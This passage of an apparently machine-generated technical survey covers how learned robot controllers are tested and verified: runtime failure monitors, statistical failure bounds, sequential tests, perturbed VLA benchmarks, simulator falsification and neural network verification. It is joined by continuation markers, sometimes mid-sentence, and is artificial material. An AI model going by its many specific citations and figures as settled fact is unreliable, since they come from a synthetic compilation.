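where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its joints lock at the moment when the weight is directly above the foot, the robot tips forward and leans by 30° after about a third of a second. So stopping is itself a multistep task for this robot. It needs a controller that can take at least one more step, and an alarm that comes while that step is still possible.

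Retrying a failed action has similar problems. If the gripper missed a cup because the camera was out of position, it will probably miss again, and if the first attempt knocked the cup over, the second starts from a worse situation. In the fetching test with disturbed movements, Nguyen and colleagues tried a simple rule that switches to a different action after a failure. The rule lowered the cost by only 1.3%, and the success rate was about one percentage point lower than without it.

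A person may understand the situation better than any of these programs, but needs time to respond, so the robot must be able to wait safely. False alarms also take the person's time. A robot that completes 20 runs an hour with a 5% false-alarm rate makes about one unnecessary call an hour, so someone supervising 30 such robots gets about one every two minutes.

### From a detection rate to the outcome of a run

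A monitor's detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it raised an alarm, usually measured on recordings of runs where nobody intervened. To estimate how many runs will fail with the monitor in use, developers also need to know how often the policy fails without it, how often the response to an alarm works in time, and how often an unnecessary response does harm.

Suppose a monitor detects 72% of failures with 5% false alarms, like one of the versions of SAFE in the first table. The robot's response to an alarm prevents half of the detected failures, but causes failure in one in ten of the interrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Without the monitor, a policy that fails in 10% of runs would fail 1,000 times in 10,000 runs.

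- The monitor detects 720 of these failures and the response prevents 360, which leaves 640.
- It also interrupts 450 of the 9,000 successful runs and spoils 45.

The total number of failed runs falls from 1,000 to 685. If the policy fails in only 1% of runs, the same monitor prevents 36 of 100 failures but spoils about 50 of the 9,900 successful runs, so the total rises from 100 to about 114. A more reliable policy therefore needs a monitor with fewer false alarms, or a response that is less likely to spoil a successful run, even if the detection rate stays the same.

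Recordings also cannot show what happens after an intervention. Once the robot has backed out of the doorway or a person has moved the cup, the run continues from a situation that may not occur in any recording. Both the policy and the monitor may be less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is also why errors can accumulate after the first mistake of a policy trained by imitation. To measure how often the whole system fails, developers have to run it with the monitor and its responses switched on and count how many complete runs fail.

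## Repeated trials and stress tests

Suppose developers run a complete system n times, with its monitor and responses switched on, and it never fails. If the true probability of failure is p per run, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get a bound at 95% confidence, the developers find the value of p for which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

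The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A robot with a failure rate above this bound would complete every trial without failing less than 5% of the time.

After 20 successes in 20 runs, the failure rate may still be as high as 13.9%. With 19 successes the bound rises to 21.6%, and with 18 to about 28%. Bringing it below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of a robot manipulation test at 10 to 60 trials. If every trial succeeds, the failure rate may still be as high as 26% after 10 trials, or 5% after 60.

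The 1,000 successes of RL-100 give a bound of about 0.3% on the average failure rate over 15 combinations of task and policy version, weighted by the number of trials of each. If one combination with 50 trials failed 5% of the time and the others never failed, the average failure rate would be 0.25%, and the system would still have had a 7.7% chance of a perfect record. A customer who only wants towels folded can use only the towel-folding trials of one policy version, and 50 successes in 50 trials give a bound of 5.8%. A developer who wants the bounds for all 15 combinations to hold together at 95% confidence can claim a bound of only about 11% for each combination with 50 trials.

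Many publications leave out the numbers needed for such a calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning-based methods for robot hands and found that only 70 were published with the number of trials behind their success rates. The definitions of success also differ. In grasping, one method counts a trial as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another if the hand holds it for half a second in simulation.

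### When the bound applies

The formula multiplies the same probability n times, so it is valid only if the runs are independent. If a robot's success depends mainly on the kitchen it works in, 1,000 runs spread over 20 kitchens provide little more evidence about a new kitchen than one run in each would. In a simulator without randomness, repeated runs from the same starting state provide no more evidence than one run.

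The policy also has to stay the same, so any retraining resets its test record. Choosing a policy by its test results also makes those results unreliable, though less obviously. A policy that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in 20 runs out of 20. If developers test ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 73%. They can avoid this error by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new runs.

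Finally, a bound from repeated trials applies only when the robot is used in conditions similar to those of the test. RL-100's lower success rate under changed conditions doesn't contradict the 0.3% bound, because that bound applies only to the original conditions.

### Failure rates required of safety functions

Functional-safety standards limit how often a safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, may fail dangerously. Industrial robots commonly have to meet performance level d of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which corresponds to one dangerous failure per 1 to 10 million hours. The level a robot needs depends on the function and on the applicable edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218.

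To apply the bound to hours instead of runs, let λ be the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. To show that λ is at most one per million hours, testers need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would take about 342 years, and a hundred robots would take almost three and a half. RL-100's seven hours of juicing in a shopping mall without a failure only rule out rates above about 0.43 failures per hour, or one every 2.3 hours.

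The comparison is fair when the learned policy itself has to keep the arm away from people. If a separate safety function does that while the policy folds towels, the comparison is unfair to the policy, which can fail once a day without hurting anyone.

Manufacturers of conventional safety functions can estimate hardware failures from data on components such as relays and sensors. No such data exist for a design error in software or for a trained network's response to an unfamiliar image. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

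### Testing for very rare failures

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to measure the reliability of aircraft-control software by testing. They assumed a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. With one copy of the system, a tester would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

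To shorten testing, developers can fix each bug they find, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after developers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement allows only about 3 × 10^−15 per input. If the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

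Work on the robot follows a similar cycle of failure, correction and retesting, so the argument also applies here. A learned policy may be a harder case, because retraining to remove one fault can introduce others, and the fitted curve does not account for these new faults.

Adding a second safeguard does not remove the difficulty. If a policy makes a dangerous mistake in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor misses one such mistake in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, provided that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistake. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the corresponding assumption for separately written versions of a program at very low failure rates. The assumption is especially doubtful when a policy and its monitor are trained on the same demonstrations.

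Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Simulators give robot developers a similar speed-up. Ten thousand simulated robots, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete three million hours in three hours. The resulting bound would apply to the simulator's floors, lighting and contact model. Extending it to a physical robot requires evidence that the simulator reproduces the rare events that matter, for which developers have the least data.

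*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the same argument about self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

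This assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even farther because deaths would be rarer. Testing for more common events, such as crashes, takes much less driving. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes.

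*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which follows from the exact formula used for the bounds above. Kalra and Paddock do use a Gaussian approximation for the 8.8-billion-mile figure, but it is reasonably accurate with 96 expected deaths.

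In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood judges that the software reliability one can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest". Robot trials can therefore settle whether a policy folds shirts 95% of the time, but they cannot show before release that it injures someone less than once in a million hours.

### Stopping a test early

Robot trials are slow and need people, so developers would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. But if they run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first favourable result, the false-positive rate rises above the intended 5%, because each test is another opportunity for a difference to appear significant by chance.

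A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. Snyder and colleagues developed one, called N-SCORE, for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. In each round, both policies run once and receive scores r₁ (new) and r₀ (old) between 0 and 1. The test keeps a running number X, which starts at 1 and changes by the rule

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier rounds. If the new policy is no better on average, X is not expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test continues. The developers can therefore look after each round, and stop and declare an improvement once X reaches 20. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. If the new policy succeeds where the old one fails in eight rounds, and the reverse never happens, X reaches 1.5^8 ≈ 25.6. Rounds in which both policies succeed or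 both fail leave X unchanged.

The scores can also give credit for partial progress. A policy that completes 90% of the task every time and one that never moves both have a success rate of 0%, but partial credit separates them quickly. Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones. At best, it needed 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size and 50% fewer than the best sequential test that uses only success or failure.

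Comparing several policies takes more trials. Six policies form 15 pairs, and dividing a 5% error budget equally leaves 0.33% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to this case. When the method decides one pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the error budget to the remaining pairs, and it concentrates new trials on the pairs that would need the fewest to decide. It can also start from a ranking obtained in simulation. If this ranking is wrong, the test takes longer, but its error rate stays within the limit. The researchers report up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods. The guarantee assumes that the tasks and environments in the trials are independent draws from a single distribution.

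Early stopping does not help with very rare failures. To keep the chance of passing a robot with failure rate p to 5% or less, a test needs at least about 3/p trials, even if every trial succeeds.

### Familiar tasks with small changes

Every bound so far applies to situations like those in the test. To see how a policy handles other situations, researchers take tasks it performs well and change the details. For VLAs, they usually start from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions.

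When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task slightly, success rates fell to or near zero for most combinations of model and task group. In one group, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time when positions changed, compared with 0% for π0 and OpenVLA. In one test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. It made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd".

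*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, varying seven aspects of the scene one at a time. The table gives success rates for five of the models under five of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera angle | Robot's starting pose | Wording of instruction | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
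| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 34.3% |

A high score in this table can be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle reworded instructions well, so Fei and colleagues tested it without any instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks but dropped clearly on the longest ones. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The model had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene and ignored the instructions.

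More recent models do better, though a large gap remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and, without further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Each variant ran only once, so the result does not show whether the model would succeed on the same variant again. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that another model's success rate falls from 90.5% at the mildest of five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the hardest.

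In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also disturbed the robot's sense of its own position and the execution of its commands. They tested seven VLAs under 22 disturbances at three strengths, in 93,800 runs including the undisturbed ones. The disturbances lowered success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. They also changed the ranking of the models. AVA-VLA was slightly ahead of CogACT without disturbances (95% against 94%) but well behind with them (49.7% against 58.3%).

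Some failures were specific to one or two models. When Chen and colleagues added distracting content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every time, even at the mildest setting, while the other five models kept at least 60% of their normal success rate. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur.

Chen and colleagues weight all 22 disturbances equally, so these averages do not predict the success rate in any particular building. In a warehouse with good cameras and a slow network, for example, delays would matter far more than blur. The results for single disturbances are more useful to a customer than the average because they show which conditions to avoid or test further.

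### New instructions in a familiar kitchen

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new tasks in a familiar simulated kitchen, instead of rewording the instructions for existing tasks. It combined phrases from ten LIBERO instructions, such as "put … on …" and "open …", with the objects in the scene to produce 234 candidate instructions. Pairwise testing reduced these to a smaller set in which every pair of choices, such as each object with each destination, still occurs at least once. Removing three instructions that were in the original benchmark left 87.

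A language model classified 24 of these as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. A human reviewer who could not see these labels agreed in 85% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether "put X in Y" makes sense when Y isn't a container.

Darwish and colleagues gave the instructions to OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5, all fine-tuned on the benchmark. Each model had succeeded at all ten original tasks, but none completed any of the 24 feasible new ones. OpenVLA instead performed or attempted a task from its training in 43 of the 87 runs. In 13 runs it created an unrequested hazard, such as tipping over a wine bottle. When told to put a rack in the stove, it switched the stove on and left it on.

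The researchers chose the 24 instructions to cover combinations, and all 87 runs took place in one scene. If the instructions were instead a random sample of feasible requests, the bound from the start of this section would limit a model's success rate on such requests to about 12%. The test also covers only models fine-tuned on ten tasks, so it does not show what a VLA with broader training could do. It does show that a model can be able to put a bowl on a plate and open a drawer without being able to recombine those skills.

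The models succeeded between 48% (OpenVLA) and 92% (π0.5) of the time when given rewordings of the ten original tasks. They did much worse on new tasks described in familiar words.

VLAs also did worst on composed tasks in *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which tested 12 models on six kinds of ability. Nine of the twelve scored zero on composed multistep tasks unlike those in training. Zhou and colleagues observed the same problem on a small scale. A model could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

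Training and guidance can reduce this weakness. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, attribute part of it to the shortcut Fei and colleagues noticed, in which the image alone determines the action. Their training method improved success on new combinations of known skills for three VLAs in two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, report gains of up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. So the zero out of 24 is a result for four policies, not a limit on all VLAs. But as Darwish and colleagues note, no finite set of instructions covers everything people might ask. An improved model would also need a new test.

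### Searching a simulator for failures

Benchmarks fix their variations in advance. In falsification, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, to try to make the robot fail. This requires a numerical measure of how close each run came to violating the specification. For "always not in collision", the measure can be the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, which is negative if the robot would have crossed the obstacle's edge.

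Take the robot from earlier that drives at 1 m/s and starts braking 1.22 m before an obstacle. Its deceleration a varies between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s², and the margin at the end of the run is 1.22 − 1/(2a) metres:

- at a = 0.6, it stops 39 cm short of the obstacle;
- at a = 0.5, 22 cm short;
- at a = 0.45, 11 cm short;
- at a = 0.4, it would need 3 cm more than it has, so it collides.

Random testing needs about 20 runs on average to find this collision. A search program that uses the shrinking margin to move towards weaker brakes finds it in four. The advantage is far greater for rare failures. If the dangerous conditions make up one millionth of the range, random testing needs about a million runs on average, but a search guided by a falling margin may need only a few dozen.

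The search for failures depends on a warning sign, such as a shrinking distance between the robot and an obstacle. If a lidar beam passes through a glass door, the robot may drive well in every simulated room until one where a door stands in its path. Its distance to other obstacles then doesn't help the program decide where to look. The program also can't find failures that involve conditions outside its search, such as an oil spill in a simulator with only dry floors.

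Adaptive stress testing extends the search to whole sequences of disturbances. The program chooses a disturbance w(t) at each step, such as a sensor error or the movement of a pedestrian, and often learns to do so by reinforcement learning. It looks for the most probable sequence that leads to a failure:

maximise log P(w(0)) + log P(w(1)) + … + log P(w(T)), subject to the run ending in failure

If the disturbances at different steps are independent, adding the logarithms of their probabilities gives the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Suppose a robot collides either after five wrong distance readings in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or after a single sensor fault with a probability of one in 100 million. The five readings together have a probability of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so they are the more urgent problem. A test of single disturbances would miss them. The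 program chooses whole sequences, so it can expose multistep failures, such as a robot that reacts sensibly to every reading and still ends up in a dead end.

Neither method measures how often the robot fails. If a search finds 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, that doesn't imply a 4% failure rate in use, because the program selected difficult runs. The probability of the most likely failure can also be far below the total probability of failure, because thousands of slightly different sequences may each lead to a collision.

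A single failing run is enough to disprove a claim such as "this robot never hits an obstacle in any case that the simulator covers". Developers can replay the run to find the cause, and if that cause also occurs on the physical robot, they can reject the claim for the real machine too. Successful runs can prove the claim only if they include every possible case. A million random runs without a collision would bound the failure rate in the simulator at about three in a million. Runs chosen by a search program do not provide this bound, because the program does not draw cases at the rates at which they occur. Their value as evidence depends on how good the program is at finding failures. Developers can check this by planting known faults, although a program that finds all of them may still miss a fault that nobody thought of.

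## Exhaustive verification of learned controllers

To test the wheeled robot's policy on every possible input, developers would have to try every combination of nine numbers. Trying only 100 values for each number would mean testing 10^18 combinations, which would take about 32 years at a billion per second and still miss everything between those values. A verifier is a program that covers every possible input at once by analyzing the network as a formula.

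### Asking for a counterexample

A verification query consists of a network N, a precondition P that says which inputs to consider, and a postcondition Q that describes the forbidden outputs. The verifier looks for an input x such that

P(x) and Q(N(x))

both hold. If it finds one, it answers SAT (short for "satisfiable") and returns x as a counterexample. The answer UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves that the network never produces a forbidden output for any allowed input. The verifier may also run out of time, and then the question stays open.

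Suppose a robot has a single distance reading x, in metres, and moves forward whenever

F(x) = max(0, x − 0.3) + max(0, 0.1 − x)

exceeds 0.05. Its designers want it never to move forward when x is 0.2 or less. Each "max" is an artificial neuron of the common ReLU type, which passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For x up to 0.2, the first neuron is always off. The second is on when x is below 0.1, and F then equals 0.1 − x, which exceeds 0.05 for any x below 0.05. The answer is SAT, with x = 0.02 as a possible counterexample.

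The Turtlebot's lidar sits in the middle of the robot, so no obstacle can be closer to it than 0.135 m. If the designers add this limit to the precondition, both neurons are off for every allowed input, F is zero, and the answer changes to UNSAT, even though the network is the same.

Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on or off, the network is linear, and standard algorithms can solve the remaining inequalities exactly. The Turtlebot's 32 neurons have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, on-off combinations. Verifiers skip most of them by calculating bounds that show which neurons cannot switch, but in the worst case the work doubles with each additional neuron.

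### Queries about several steps

To ask about k steps, developers chain k copies of the network with a model f of how the world responds:

x(2) = f( x(1), N(x(1)) ), x(3) = f( x(2), N(x(2)) ), and so on up to x(k)

The precondition now applies to x(1), and the postcondition can refer to the whole sequence. A 12-step query about the Turtlebot contains 12 × 32 = 384 neurons, and the number of on-off combinations has 116 digits.

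The model f is often the harder part. When a robot drives forward, its next lidar readings depend on surroundings it may not have seen yet. If f allows every possible new reading, obstacles can vanish between steps, and the verifier may return counterexamples that could never happen.

An UNSAT answer for k steps does not rule out a failure at step k + 1. For example, a robot that drives straight ahead in 5 cm steps with one metre of free space passes a 20-step collision query but crashes on step 21. To cover runs of any length, developers need an induction argument, such as the one for the braking robot's invariant set. A counterexample, however, can establish a failure that lasts forever. If a deterministic policy without memory returns to exactly the same observation in unchanged surroundings, it will repeat the same actions endlessly.

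### 780 policies for one robot

Amir and colleagues used this fact to look for infinite loops. They trained policies for the Turtlebot with PPO and two older reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDQN and Reinforce. For each algorithm they used 52 random seeds and saved copies at five stages of training, which gave 780 policies in total. Every policy had reached its target in at least 96% of runs during training, so success rate, the usual measure, gave little reason to prefer one over another.

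The researchers designed the robot's software with verification in mind. They reduced the layers from 64 neurons in an earlier design to 16, and the possible actions from five to three. The rewards stayed about the same.

They then checked six properties. Three concern collisions and need only one step. In each, one lidar beam (straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right) detects an obstacle less than 18.5 cm away, while the other six readings are at least 20 cm. The forbidden output is *forward*, which would cause a collision within two steps. The other three properties concern loops on the spot:

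- a right turn followed immediately by a left turn, which returns the robot to where it was (2 steps);
- a full circle of left turns (12 steps of 30°);
- a full circle of right turns (12 steps).

The verifier can check for these loops with very little modelling of the world and no map of the arena, using an encoding that the paper calls a sliding window. The lidar beams are 30° apart and the robot turns by 30°, so after a right turn each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If the readings from left to right were l₁ to l₇, they are now l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same and the angle to it changes by 30°.

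The researchers ran 4,680 queries (780 policies times six properties) on Marabou, a neural network verifier, with a limit of 12 hours each. The table shows how many policies violated each property, out of those for which Marabou returned an answer.

| Property | Steps | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 1 | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision front left | 1 | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
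| Collision front right | 1 | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Alternating turns | 2 | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Circle of left turns | 12 | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Circle of right turns | 12 | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that satisfied all six were trained with PPO.

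Running time grew quickly with the number of steps. One-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and 12-step queries a few hours. The 9.6% of queries that reached the time limit were all 12-step queries. About 29% of 12-step queries therefore went unanswered, and for DDQN the share was more than half.

More training did not always help. Some policies that avoided full circles at one stage of training no longer did at a later one. The researchers counted 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

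### Verification compared with gradient search

Gradient search can find violations with less computation. It starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score of the forbidden action. It found 1,421 (67%) of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found. The share was 88% for Reinforce but only 53% for DDQN.

The search was fairly weak, however. Amir and colleagues ran it once per query, from the centre of the allowed range, with 40 steps of 0.01. If each step changes an input by at most 0.01, the search can only reach values between 0.1 and 0.9 for the angle to the target, which runs from 0 to 1. Many random starting points would probably have uncovered more violations, though even a much better search can't return UNSAT. The comparison shows only that a simple search can miss a third of the faults in a very small network.

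### Rare violations and narrow proofs

Nearly all of the policies with a 96% success rate violate a collision property. The two results are compatible because SAT means only that at least one bad input exists. A verifier returns SAT both for a policy that drives into obstacles on half of the allowed inputs and for one that does so on one in a billion.

Some counterexamples may also never occur in use. A policy that always turns away from obstacles at 40 cm will rarely have one 18 cm ahead, so its reaction at that distance hardly matters unless somebody puts an obstacle there. Amir and colleagues showed that such faults are real by reproducing collisions and loops on the physical robot, but did not measure how often they occur. They also trained the Reinforce and PPO policies to choose actions at random with learned probabilities, then verified them as if they were deterministic. A policy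 that kept its randomness could eventually escape a loop.

The UNSAT answers also do not rule out every one-step violation. The verifier counted a violation only if the score for *forward* beat both other scores by a set margin, but the robot moves forward however small the lead is. The researchers chose a margin larger than the gap between the best and second-best action in 75% of ordinary decisions. The number of violations is therefore, if anything, too low, and the two policies that passed might still drive into an obstacle when the scores are close.

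Several dangerous situations also fall outside the queries:

- A flat wall 15 cm ahead gives readings of about 17 cm in the two neighbouring beams. The collision queries require those readings to be at least 20 cm, so none of them covers this wall.
- At 18 cm from the lidar, neighbouring beams are more than 9 cm apart, so a chair leg can stand between them without either beam hitting it.
- A robot that repeats left, left, right, right stays on the spot forever without violating any of the three loop properties. So does one that drives around the same sofa again and again, though it at least keeps moving.

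Passing all six checks doesn't prove that the robot reaches its target. One of the two successful policies moves forward with an obstacle as little as 42 cm ahead, while the other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm. The second policy may therefore never reach a target half a metre in front of a wall. Amir and colleagues state that they replaced the liveness property with the absence of certain loops because they could not formulate progress towards the target without a map.

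The method still worked well for choosing between policies. It distinguished 780 candidates that looked almost equally good in training, usually within seconds for the one-step properties.

### Computing everywhere the robot can go

The Turtlebot queries could leave out most of the physics because the robot only turned on the spot. For a moving robot, many verifiers use closed-loop reachability. They start with the set of all permitted starting states and compute a set that contains every action the network may choose there. They then use a model of motion to compute a set containing every possible next state, and repeat the process from that set. If none of these state sets touches the unsafe region, no run that the model covers can enter it during the time analyzed.

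The exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes. These shapes include extra states, which can cause false alarms but can never cause the software to miss a collision. The extra states accumulate with each step. Suppose a robot is off course by x, between −1 and 1 cm, and feedback corrects half of the deviation at each step. The new deviation is x − 0.5x, which is at most 0.5 cm in size. A program that bounds the two terms separately gets 1 cm for the first and 0.5 cm for the second, and adds them to get 1.5 cm. After ten steps, the true deviation is at most a hundredth of a millimetre, but the computed bound is 58 cm.

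Manganaris and colleagues describe this compounding error as a serious problem for early tools. Many later tools use Taylor models, which represent each quantity as a polynomial plus a small error interval. This lets the program cancel the two terms that contain the same x. Developers can also divide the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately. If the computed set still touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the robot can't reach.

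### A racing car in a hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) applied closed-loop reachability to a small racing car, the F1/10. A neural network steered it through a hallway with a right-angled turn, using only lidar. The motor ran at constant throttle, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The researchers wanted to prove that the car would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting position in a 20 cm range. The network made ten decisions a second, so the proof had to cover 70 decisions in a row.

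The model had one part for the car's motion and another that calculated each lidar reading from the car's position and the surrounding walls. Near a corner, small uncertainty about the position can make it unclear which wall a laser beam hits. The verifier, Verisig, then has to analyze each possibility separately, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of beams.

The car's lidar has 1,081 beams. The researchers trained 12 controllers that used only 21 beams and verified ten of them, including networks with two layers of 128 neurons. For a network with 41 beams and two layers of 64 neurons, they completed the proof for all but two of the 100 pieces of the starting range within 24 hours. No controller with 61 beams passed verification.

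For the slowest of the verified controllers, each half-centimetre piece took 6.4 hours on average, so all 40 pieces needed more than ten days of computing, although they could run in parallel. Reasoning about the network took only about 5% to 20% of the time for the verified controllers. Most of the time was spent reasoning about the car and its surroundings, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much.

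Ivanov and colleagues then drove the physical car in a hallway with the same dimensions. They tested each of the 12 controllers ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is easier than staying 30 cm away. Adding up their results gives the following numbers of safe runs:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
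|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. The proofs were correct under the assumption that every laser beam returns the distance to the nearest wall, but when a shiny surface deflects a beam, the lidar reports free space. Even in the covered hallway, some beams went missing and caused crashes. In simulations with five beams removed near the corner, the four controllers tested stayed safe in 24% to 83% of runs. The researchers tried to train a controller that could cope with such faults, but failed.

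The paper describes the verification result as strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered hallway. But the two unverified controllers crashed only once in 20 runs there, which is too few crashes to show a difference between verified and unverified controllers. The results do suggest that the model was fairly accurate when the lidar worked.

Ivanov and colleagues published a proof of a safety property covering 70 consecutive decisions by learned controllers two years before Amir and colleagues wrote that existing methods could not give rigorous guarantees about multistep robotic systems. The later claim was therefore false if read literally, but it was closer to the truth as a description of what a robot's owner could rely on. The proofs covered seven seconds in one hallway, and shiny surfaces were enough to violate their assumptions. Extending them to a whole lap would also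 have required showing that the car always leaves one hallway in a state from which the proof for the next can start.

### Bounds on single actions

More recent work often verifies less than a complete run. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to drive among eight cylindrical obstacles. Their method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst 10% of runs instead of the average over all runs. They used networks with only 26 neurons per hidden layer to keep verification feasible.

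After training, a tool called POLAR calculated limits on the speed and turning rate that the policy could choose if each observation was off by up to 0.01. This took about 2.5 seconds per state. The researchers then simulated nine combinations of speed and turning rate from within these limits and checked whether any caused a collision before the next decision. The safety rate is the share of states along recorded runs for which none of the nine caused a collision.

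Only the action limits are formally proved. He and colleagues state that the collision check tests samples and is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". The check also covers only one decision ahead, so a state can pass even when a later collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Mean cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| TD3 (no safety constraint) | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
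| RCPO (limits expected cost) | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |

He et al. emphasise that RCPO had a lower mean cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate, and conclude that verification can reveal risks that the mean cost doesn't show. VIA did collide less often than RCPO, which supports their conclusion. But the unconstrained policy had a higher safety rate than RCPO and collided almost four times as often, so the safety rate can also be misleading. It is a share of all states, so a single bad state barely changes it, even though one is enough to end a run in a collision.

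In 500 trials on a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, the safety rate was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation, but the share of runs with a collision rose from 1.7% to 8%.

### Policies that use cameras

Even describing the allowed inputs is difficult when they are images. A precondition can limit a lidar reading to between 13.5 and 18.5 cm, but no simple range of pixel values corresponds to "a chair is in the way". Verifiers therefore usually start from one recorded image and check whether small changes to its pixels can change the output by more than a chosen amount.

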